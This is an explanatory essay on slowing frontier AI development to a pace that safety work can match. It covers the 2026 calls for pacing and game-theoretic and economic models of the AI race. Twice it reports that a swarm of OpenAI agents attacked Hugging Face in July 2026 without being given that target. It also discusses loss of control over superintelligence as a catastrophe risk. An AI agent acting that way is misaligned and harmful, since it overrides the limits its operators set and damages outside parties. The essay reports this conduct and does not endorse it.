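# Coordinating on a middle pace of AI development, between racing and prohibition

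## What is a middle pace of AI development, and who is calling for one?

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time, including unreleased ones. A small number of developers, which may be companies or state programmes, train them. The best known are American companies: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; Meta; and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot compete with them. During 2026 the heads of several American developers began to argue that this competition was moving too fast to be safe, and that developers should slow down together without stopping.

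Racing means advancing AI capabilities as fast as resources allow, whatever the state of safety work. Pacing, the middle pace, means advancing them only as fast as safety work can keep up. A pause temporarily halts capability gains, with the option to resume. A prohibition bans building systems above some level, with no scheduled end.

A middle pace of AI development keeps the capability of the best existing system at or below the highest level that current safety work can handle, while racing lets capability grow regardless of that limit. Safety work here includes testing, safeguards against misuse and theft, and alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Because the pace depends on safety work rather than the calendar, development may move very quickly if AI tools speed up safety research, but it pauses for as long as that research stalls.

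Many supporters of a middle pace expect quick progress. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes one supporter, Ball, who wants a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's". However, neither C nor S has an agreed unit. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred "pacing" to "pause". Without a measure, a developer can exceed the agreed pace and sincerely believe that it has not.

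Restraint can happen at three levels, with a different obstacle at each:

- **One company** can slow down alone. Huamani and Chan, in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), noted that the leading companies could in theory do so at any time. Rivals that kept going would then take the lead, and probably the customers.
- **The companies of one country** can slow down together, but competition law may forbid rivals to agree on holding back their products. There is also a ceiling. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts it at the lead that American companies have over Chinese ones. If they slow down by more than that, he wrote in a passage quoted by Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Chinese projects "will pull ahead".
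- **Rival states** can agree to slow down, which would lift the ceiling. No higher authority can enforce their agreement, however, and each would have to check on work that the other prefers to hide.

### Restraint as a game

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to pace or race. The numbers below are invented for illustration. Higher is better, and A's result comes first.

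| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A party's best reply is the choice that serves it best, given what the other party does. If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by pacing and 2 by racing. Racing is therefore A's best reply in both cases, and B's too, since B faces the same payoffs. Both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both paced. Mutual racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither party gains by changing its choice alone. A game in which each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint, is called a prisoner's dilemma.

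The result depends heavily on the payoff of 4 for racing past a restrained rival. Doing so may mainly raise the risk of a disaster that would also hit the developer that races. If its payoff is therefore only 2, pacing becomes the best reply to pacing, and racing remains the best reply to racing. The game then has two equilibria, and game theorists call it an assurance game, or stag hunt. Each party will hold back if it trusts the other to do the same.

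The table describes one choice, but developers choose again with every new model. Repetition can sustain restraint even though racing while the other developer paces still yields 4. Suppose each developer paces for as long as the other has paced, and races forever after a breach. If p is the probability, after each round, that another round follows, steady pacing yields an average total of 3/(1 − p). A breach yields 4 at once and 2 in each later round, for an average total of 4 + 2p/(1 − p). Pacing does at least as well whenever p is one half or more. Each developer holds back to avoid losing future cooperation, so the restraint weakens if a developer thinks that one successful breakout (a secret advance while the others keep to the agreement) would settle the contest for good.

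For an agreement to be stable, no party can gain by leaving it, and it must survive shocks and mistakes. A policy of racing forever after any breach helps deter parties from leaving, but it also means that one false alarm, such as a misread electricity bill at a data centre, would permanently end the cooperation.

### Recursive self-improvement

The pace of AI development became an urgent question in 2026 largely because of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. In its full form, this happens without human involvement. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, the best-known early statement of the idea is I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence.

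AI research consists of choosing experiments, writing code, running it and interpreting the results. When an AI system takes over some of these steps, the research speeds up, and the better system that results can take over more of them. Capabilities may then grow faster with each new system. Safety work will speed up as much only if AI systems can do it too and people can check what they produce.

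It is uncertain how far the loop had closed by late 2026. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that full recursive self-improvement was not inevitable and that "we are not there yet". They reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. Engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, according to Fortune's summary (2026). Both figures are the company's own and measure code output, which can grow much faster than research insight. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) in May that he saw a better than 60% chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028.

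Outsiders had reason for some suspicion, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick saw "some marketing" in the company's account, along with very sincere beliefs. But the concern extends well beyond Anthropic. Clark wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) with a group that includes the academic pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

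The loop makes slowing down more valuable, because capabilities could outrun safety work within months. But a small lead could also compound into a large one, which makes cheating on an agreement about pace more tempting.

### The calls for restraint, 2023 to 2026

The first prominent call was for a pause. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risks, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange it quickly. The letter gathered more than 31,000 signatures, including Elon Musk's, but the developers did not pause. It also anticipated later proposals for pacing by quoting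 OpenAI's suggestion that the most advanced projects might at some point agree to limit the growth of computing power for new models.

In October 2025 the institute moved from calling for a pause to calling for a prohibition. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the launch of its new statement on 22 October. The signatories wanted no development of superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". They ranged from Hinton and Bengio to Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, and the institute has counted about 134,000 signatures.

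The signatories disagreed about what they had signed. One wrote in Asia Times that it was an unequivocal call for a global ban. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. A prohibition that ends when safety is proven resembles pacing with a very high safety standard. It differs from pacing most in its demand for public consent, which no amount of safety research could satisfy.

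The next calls came from inside the industry. In June 2026, Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development, as Scientific American reported. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Amodei, Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. *Pacing the Frontier* describes each company and country as under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow", which is a prisoner's dilemma. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that deliberate pacing would need, but it does not yet ask anyone to slow down.

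Amodei went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models, and gave two reasons. AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. And in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the software platform Hugging Face, a target that nobody had given them. He proposed three steps, which need not come in strict order:

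1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives independent assessors continuing, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and its training processes as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support because of legal obstacles.
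3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, China above all. These might begin with a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses and extend to a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement.

In 2026 Amodei favoured something close to a pause, but he still wrote that pausing in 2023 made "little sense" because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that current models show many of the relevant faults, so an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

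The argument is stronger for alignment research, which needs suitable models to study, than for institutions. The 2023 signatories said that during the six-month pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety protocols while policymakers worked on new regulators, an auditing system and the tracking of large computing clusters. None of that work had to wait for deceptive models. Three years later, the employees' statement still listed governance tools among the things the world lacked.

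### Three camps

Opponents of a slowdown most often cite competition with China. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump said the United States must not lose its lead and that "whoever wins AI wins". David Sacks, a former Trump official, also argued that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. Yet he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. That dare is odd as a strategy against China and makes more sense as a test of the companies' sincerity.

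Other critics fear the companies' market power. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by any other name" (The Indian Express, *Should frontier AI development slow down?*). The Chinese newspaper Global Times saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that an unrestrained commercial race is dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself, especially at the urging of the company that was winning. A government could meet that objection by setting the pace itself.

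Supporters of a middle pace want the benefits of AI and a lead over authoritarian states, and they expect to keep most of both. Amodei argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage and may greatly improve safety. Within nine hours of his essay, Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had endorsed its direction. They agreed less on the details. Amodei wanted relief from competition law before some kinds of coordination, while Altman said companies could begin without waiting for it. Berkowitz observed that it was still unclear whether they agreed on what "slow" means.

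Those who want a stop reply that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, so there is no safe speed at which to approach one. They add that controllable tools built for particular problems in health or energy can deliver much of what people want from AI. They also claim public support. In a US poll that the Future of Life Institute released with its 2025 statement, 64% said superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% favoured the unregulated status quo. The institute was campaigning on the issue when it published the poll. In the Senate, Bernie Sanders has pushed to force a pause and ban the most advanced AI.

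In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected that course as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states might build the technology first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz, again as thezvi, found no explanation of why Amodei believes that developers can build it safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he asked Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it bound every relevant party. The answer would show whether the two camps disagree largely about whether anyone could enforce a stop or about the danger itself.

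## Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust?

The AI race is a prisoner's dilemma if each side would rather race when its rival holds back, and an assurance game, which some theorists call a trust dilemma, if each would rather hold back too. Several models base this comparison on the value of winning, the harm from losing and the chance of catastrophe, and they do not all result in the same game.

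### One rivalry, three games

The simplest version is in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND. The paper models two countries competing to build AGI, meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Each country either develops at a baseline rate or accelerates by moving resources away from reducing risk. The winner gets a payoff of A, and the loser gets B, which is usually smaller but still positive because the loser can adopt the technology later.

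If both countries choose the same speed, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm c, which stands for catastrophes such as loss of control over the AI, its use to make weapons, or a war between great powers.

Accelerating past a slower rival therefore adds (0.5 − x)(A − B) to a country's expected prize but subtracts c from its payoff. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain exceeds c and an assurance game if c exceeds the gain. With invented values of A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.2, the gain is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. The table shows one country's results under three assumptions about c.

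| Cost of catastrophe | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7.4 | 2.6 | 5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 4 | 6 | 4.4 | −0.4 | 2 | Assurance game |
| 1 if one races, 6 if both do | 6 | 7.4 | 2.6 | 0 | Chicken |

In a game of chicken, a country does best to race if its rival holds back and to give way if its rival races. Each country would like to be the one that races, so it gains by convincing the other that it will never yield. Abraham and colleagues think chicken unlikely under their own assumptions, in which one racer creates as much risk as two. But they acknowledge that the game would change if two racers created more risk than one, which is quite plausible because two racers push each other to cut corners.

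Rivals can also play more than one of these games at once. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses such games to test AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas but adopting safe practices as a stag hunt. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, finds that cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment, when added to a race model, could create conditions for cooperation.

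### Trading safety for speed

The countries in the RAND model can choose between only two speeds, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets each team choose any safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Each team also has a random capability between 0 and μ. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability equal to the winning team's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

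A team's own success is worth 1 to it, a rival's success is worth 1 − e, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Here e is the enmity between teams: at e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill counts for more than cutting corners.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But with n teams, it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en). If that exceeds 1, teams choose complete safety. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety.

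Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

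Information raises the risk because teams can use it to judge when a gamble is worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions, since it has little other chance of winning. When all capabilities are public, the leading team always wins, but it can take precautions only up to Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. Beyond that, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut its own safety and overtake. The winner is therefore less safe when its lead is narrow. Teams that do not know the race is close cannot respond by cutting precautions.

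However, public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and skill matters little. Extra teams can also reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

An agreement on pace needs enough openness for developers to check that their rivals are keeping their promises. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing how capable rivals are can make the race more dangerous. Inspectors would avoid much of this problem if they confirmed that a developer is within a limit without revealing how close it is to a breakthrough. Armstrong and colleagues concede that total secrecy also has a drawback, because it makes trust harder to build.

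Later work gives information a more favourable role. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, examines how rivals' knowledge of one another affects such races. Abraham and colleagues cite it as showing that changes in that knowledge can promote cooperation. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, cites it for the claims that restraint becomes easier to sustain as the winner's advantage shrinks and that the temptation to cut corners is strongest when rivals are nearly level.

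### The argument for a problem of trust

People who think a race is unavoidable usually point to how much the winner would gain. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a delay of a few months could leave a country permanently behind. He therefore expected any arms control around superintelligence to be very unstable, because a country could too easily break out of it.

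Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept that winning the race could bring a decisive advantage and argue that this is why racing is a mistake. If superintelligence could disable a rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival would have good reason to attack the project before it succeeded. If the system were stronger than any army, losing control of it would threaten the state that built it. Even if the state kept control, a few people would gain enormous power at home, which in the United States could end liberal democracy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

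Katzke and Futerman conclude that informed states would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others to race. This follows only if racing is too dangerous even for a state whose rival has stopped. A lone racer would still face the threat of attack and the dangers of concentrated power, but its risk of losing control of its AI might fall a good deal, because no rival would be hurrying it. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, when capabilities are public, a team with a long enough lead takes every precaution. A rival's sincere restraint could therefore make careful cheating more attractive.

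In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start from the payoffs that supporters of racing have in mind and revise them one step at a time. They intend only the ranking of the payoffs to matter.

| Revision | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: the case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Count the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
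| Doubt that winning is decisive | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Count the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first revision makes a race more harmful, but the game is still a prisoner's dilemma because racing alone yields 4 rather than 3. The argument that the race is a trust problem depends on the other two revisions.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the leader in an AI race may not be able to dominate its rivals. AI may improve in many small steps, and a system that could dominate rivals fifteen steps behind might not dominate those one step behind. Rivals could also stay close by stealing the leading model, or could sabotage the data centres that run it. Rapid recursive self-improvement might open a much larger gap, but it would also make the winner more likely to lose control of its AI.

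The last revision adds what rivals could gain by working together, such as joint safety research and a lower risk of war. Without those gains, a side facing a restrained rival would get a payoff of 3 whether it held back or raced, and any small bonus for winning would make the game a prisoner's dilemma again.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's risk estimates could also produce a game of chicken, because they note that extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival. If mutual racing were worth −1 in the second row instead of 1, a country facing a determined racer would do better to give way. They take no position on whether to race against a rival that is certain to race regardless. They think no rival is certain to race, and that racing makes a rival more likely to do so.

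*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* puts a figure on the point at which the game changes.

In that 2026 LessWrong post, both sides get 0 if neither builds superintelligence. If one side wins the race and keeps control of its AI, it gets W and the other gets −W. The winner loses control with probability q, in which case both sides get D, a large negative number. Racing against a restrained rival is therefore worth (1 − q)W + qD, which falls below 0 once q exceeds W/(W − D). If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, a risk above 10% turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. If the two are equally large, the threshold is 50%.

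That formula leaves out the harm from losing, because a party cannot lose to a rival that has stopped. But the worse it is to lose, the more confident each party must be that the other will hold back.

### How costly must a catastrophe be?

Roussel and colleagues built the most detailed of these models to ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interests. Two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose to race or pause. W, which runs from 0 to 1 in this model, measures how decisive winning is. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W. C is the harm from losing control of the AI, in units of a safe win. A state that pauses takes complete precautions. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe for both, based on surveys of AI experts.

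Δ is the frontrunner's lead, and σ is technological uncertainty. If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where e here is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. A state that races while the other pauses gains the equivalent of 0.15 in lead.

Let P be a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and let B be 0.15/σ. The state has two thresholds:

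- If its rival pauses, it should pause too when C is at least (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−B))(1 − P) − 1.
- If its rival races, it should still pause when C is at least (0.85W/0.15)(e^B − 1)(1 − P) − 1.

For two equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, racing alone raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to about 82%. The thresholds are about 1.59 and 8.86. The table shows a state's expected results at three values of C.

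| C | Both pause | It races alone | It pauses alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.31 | −0.18 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

At a cost of 1, each state races whatever the other does, and at a cost of 10, each pauses whatever the other does. At a cost of 4, each does what it expects the other to do, so pausing requires trust. With these payoffs, a state should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 31% likely to pause. At a cost of 2, the threshold rises to 79%.

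Restraint is easier when victory is less decisive or the outcome is more uncertain. Reducing W to 0.7 lowers the thresholds to about 0.81 and 5.91. Keeping W at 1 and doubling σ lowers them to about 0.76 and 2.16, because a state that sprints can no longer be confident of winning.

Unequal states face a further problem, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion. Suppose the frontrunner leads by 0.2, again with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. When C is between about 1.35 and 3.56, the frontrunner pauses whatever its rival does, and the laggard races. Racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%, so it accepts the danger. This is a problem for any plan in which American companies give up part of their lead to improve safety. The leader's caution would be sensible, but it would not by itself persuade the follower to slow down.

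When both states pause in the model, one of them still wins safely, so equal states each expect half the prize. This "pause" resembles slow, careful development more than a moratorium. If mutual pausing were worth nothing, as in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the first threshold in the example would rise from 1.59 to 5.67. States would therefore have to fear catastrophe much more to sustain a stop that gives up the prize altogether.

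Roussel and colleagues argue that governments and the public increasingly see the risk as serious, citing open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park and the new AI safety institutes. This evidence shows growing concern, but not whether any leader thinks a catastrophe would be four times as bad as winning the race would be good, and little of it covers opinion in China. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its contributors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

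### Different fears and the wish to win

In the examples so far, both sides have the same view of the danger. Suppose instead that one of two equal states puts C at 4 and the other puts it at 1. The second will race whatever the first does. The first would join a mutual pause, but if the second races, its best reply is to race too. The less worried state therefore decides the outcome for both. If the first state put C at 10, it would pause alone and the other would probably win.

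Even two states that are worried about AI may fail to agree if each thinks the other is not worried. Talking about the danger has limited value, because a state that plans to race has reason to exaggerate its fears to get its rival to pause. Abraham and colleagues therefore want both a shared assessment of the risk and ways to check what each country does. Evidence that both sides can examine for themselves, such as a serious accident or a replicated experiment, should be more persuasive than either side's statements.

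Leaders may also want to win for reasons other than security, such as national pride or a wish to dominate. Katzke and Futerman assume that states care mainly about survival, as many supporters of racing also claim. In the RAND example, a catastrophe cost of 4 produced an assurance game when leaders valued victory at 10. If they value it at 20, the gain from racing alone rises from 2.4 to 5.4. That exceeds the catastrophe cost, so the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again, even though leaders' view of the danger hasn't changed.

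Two sides that want to win strongly enough may have no reason to bargain. In a game called deadlock, both sides prefer a race to mutual restraint. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* finds that this can happen when the benefit of winning exceeds the harm of losing and the risk of doom is very low. A reader of the post suggested that a leader might have a personal motive, seeing superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living almost indefinitely. Armstrong and colleagues leave out a worse case, in which a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success. Better monitoring would not help in either case, because the parties would not want an agreement.

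### Where a middle pace fits

Most of these models allow only two choices, racing or holding back, and several treat holding back as a complete stop. They cannot by themselves show whether developers would keep to an agreed middle pace, because they leave out small violations. A developer might be tempted to run one training project early or shorten a safety test, since the gain would be small but so would the added danger and the chance that anyone noticed.

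The model by Armstrong and colleagues allows for a stable middle position. When two teams compete without knowing their own or each other's capability, and enmity and μ are both 1, each team settles at a safety level of one half. They reach this level through competition, without any agreement, but it leaves a 50% chance of disaster. A pacing agreement would have to keep both teams well above the safety level they would choose on their own.

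Roussel and colleagues suggest giving states a third option of continuing development while putting more effort into safety. They expect this to be the rational choice in a "Goldilocks-zone" of very specific circumstances, but they have not yet modelled it. Estimating the size of that zone requires a model in which developers can adjust their speed as the technology advances.

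## When would two self-interested developers slow down without being forced?

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model when two developers that care only about profit would slow to a safe pace without government intervention. The answer depends mainly on how dangerous racing is. If the danger is small, both race. If it is large, a leader slows down even when it expects its rival to race. In between, each slows down if it expects the other to.

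*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts what two AI chief executives said about pausing at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so", and Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world. Neither answer committed a company to pausing. An economic model can help show when a developer's own profits would give it reason to do so.

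### Two developers and a moving safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, each developer picks a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any moment. Racing for one unit of time adds one unit of capability. The frontier is the leading developer's capability. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Two developers pace when they move along the threshold together at speed g.

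There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, both developers face a hazard λ, the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that none has happened yet. A disaster permanently ends both their profits. The hazard can grow as the frontier moves further above the threshold, and it continues during a pause until safety catches up.

A developer with capability A, facing a rival with capability B, earns profit at the rate e^(αA − βB). Here α measures how much its own progress raises its profit, and β measures how much its rival's progress lowers it. Since α is larger than β, both earn more when they advance together. A developer values profit t units of time away at e^(−rt) of its amount, where the discount rate r is higher for a more impatient developer.

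Suppose the developers start level with each other and with the threshold. If both pace forever, their profits grow at the rate g(α − β) and they face no danger. For every unit of current profit, pacing is worth

P = 1/(r − g(α − β)).

If both race forever, their profits grow faster, at α − β, but the hazard works like an extra discount rate. With a constant hazard, racing is worth

R = 1/(r − (α − β) + λ).

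For a hazard that rises with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh calculate an effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value.

### Low, middling and high danger

In one illustration, Fudenberg and Koh set α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5. Pacing is then worth 1/2.5 = 0.40, and racing is worth 1/(2 + λ).

| Effective hazard | Both pace | Both race | Equilibria |
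|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.435 | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.345 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.313 | Pacing only |

The outcome changes at two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5 and (1 − g)α = 1. Both come from comparing the hazard with the profit growth a developer gives up by slowing down. Racing instead of pacing adds 1 − g units of capability per unit of time. If both developers slow down, each one's profit growth falls by (1 − g)(α − β), because each also loses less to its rival's progress. If one slows down and its rival's speed doesn't change, its profit growth falls by (1 − g)α.

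**Below 0.5**, the growth from racing outweighs the hazard for each developer, even when both race. A developer that races from a tie can never fall behind, and it would create the same danger whether or not its rival raced too. At a hazard of 0.3, racing therefore guarantees it at least 0.435, which is more than the 0.40 it could get from pacing. Both developers prefer the race, so this is not a prisoner's dilemma. The public may well not prefer it, because a hazard of 0.3 means a 26% chance of disaster within one unit of time and certain disaster eventually.

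**At hazards between 0.5 and 1**, the developers are in an assurance game, where slowing down is worthwhile only if both do it. At a hazard of 0.9, each gets 0.40 if both slow down and 0.345 if both race, but a developer that is sure the other will race does best to race too. If they start out tied, slowing down alone doesn't reduce the danger, because the rival then sets the frontier.

**Above 1**, slowing down is worthwhile for a leader even if its rival never stops racing, so it is no longer an equilibrium for both developers to race in every situation.

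### Letting the follower catch up

Under the pacing strategy, the developer that is behind keeps racing. This is harmless as long as the other developer is further ahead, since only the frontier creates danger. The leader may race to a chosen distance above the threshold, but then it waits until the threshold or its rival catches up. Once the developers are level and the threshold has caught up, both pace. If they are level but slightly above the threshold, they pause until it reaches them.

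Fudenberg and Koh consider a leader that is exactly at the threshold and 0.1 units of capability ahead, with an effective hazard of 0.9. If the leader paces at 0.5 and the follower races at 1, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. Until then, the leader's profit stays flat because its own progress and its rival's cancel out. That safe period is worth 0.150 to the leader. The delay reduces the value of what comes next to 0.549 of its full value.

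- If both developers then pace, the leader gets 0.150 + 0.549 × 0.40, or about 0.370 in total.
- If the follower keeps racing, the leader has to race as well and gets 0.150 + 0.549 × 0.345, or about 0.340.
- If the leader never slows down, it gets 0.345.

The leader therefore slows down only if its rival will too, so racing can persist even though both developers prefer pacing. But in this example, the leader loses only about 1.5% of its value if it tries slowing down and the rival doesn't join, and gains about 7% if the rival does. On these figures, a leader that is unsure about its rival should try slowing down if it thinks the chance of cooperation is above about 17%.

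At a constant hazard of 1.2, the same pause followed by a race is worth 0.322, while racing at once is worth 0.313. A leader would pause even if it knew its rival would keep racing.

Developers that are already too far above the threshold will not pause, because they would lose growth while their existing systems remained dangerous. With a constant hazard of 0.9, two evenly matched developers will pause only if safety can catch up within about 0.12 units of time. If safety needs longer than that, the pacing strategy never ends the race. This is a problem for the calls to slow down in 2026, because incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face suggest that some systems may already be past what safety work can handle.

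### What makes pacing easier

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain because developers give up less growth by keeping to the threshold. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4. Developers facing a constant hazard of 0.3 could sustain only racing before, but can now sustain pacing as well. If g reaches 0.9, universal racing stops being an equilibrium for them.

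But safety progress does not always remove the racing equilibrium, even when it is almost as fast as racing. Suppose the hazard is zero at the threshold and rises in proportion to the frontier's distance above it. As g approaches 1, racing gives a developer less extra growth, but it also takes the frontier above the threshold more slowly, so the extra danger shrinks along with the extra profit.

Patience makes pacing more attractive to a developer if the hazard rises during a race, because a patient developer gives more weight to later dangers. If the hazard is constant, patience does not affect the cutoffs.

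Fudenberg and Koh also consider the threat to race forever after any breach. If the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, each developer does best to race once the other does, so the threat is credible. It sustains permanent pacing whenever each developer prefers joint pacing to joint racing at every later level of capability.

At a hazard of 0.3, both developers prefer to race, so the threat cannot sustain pacing. If they discount the future heavily enough, every credible agreement at such a low hazard leads to racing, however complicated its terms. This stronger result would apply in the example only if r exceeded 4.7.

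Cooperation between developers can also be unsafe. Fudenberg and Koh show that two developers can sometimes both earn more by taking turns at risky development above the threshold than by pacing. This requires r + λ to be smaller than α, which is not true in the example. Still, the result gives outsiders a reason to look at what an agreement between developers allows, as well as whether the developers keep to it.

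### When progress is hidden

In the model so far, each developer sees its rival's capability immediately. In practice, developers use new systems internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag L between developing a system and deploying it. During the lag, the system is invisible to the rival and brings neither profit nor danger.

A developer can now race in secret for L units of time before its rival finds out and starts racing too. By then it has a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps for as long as both race. With the example's parameters and a constant hazard of 0.9, secret racing is worth

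B(L) = 0.4167 − 0.0718e^(−2.4L).

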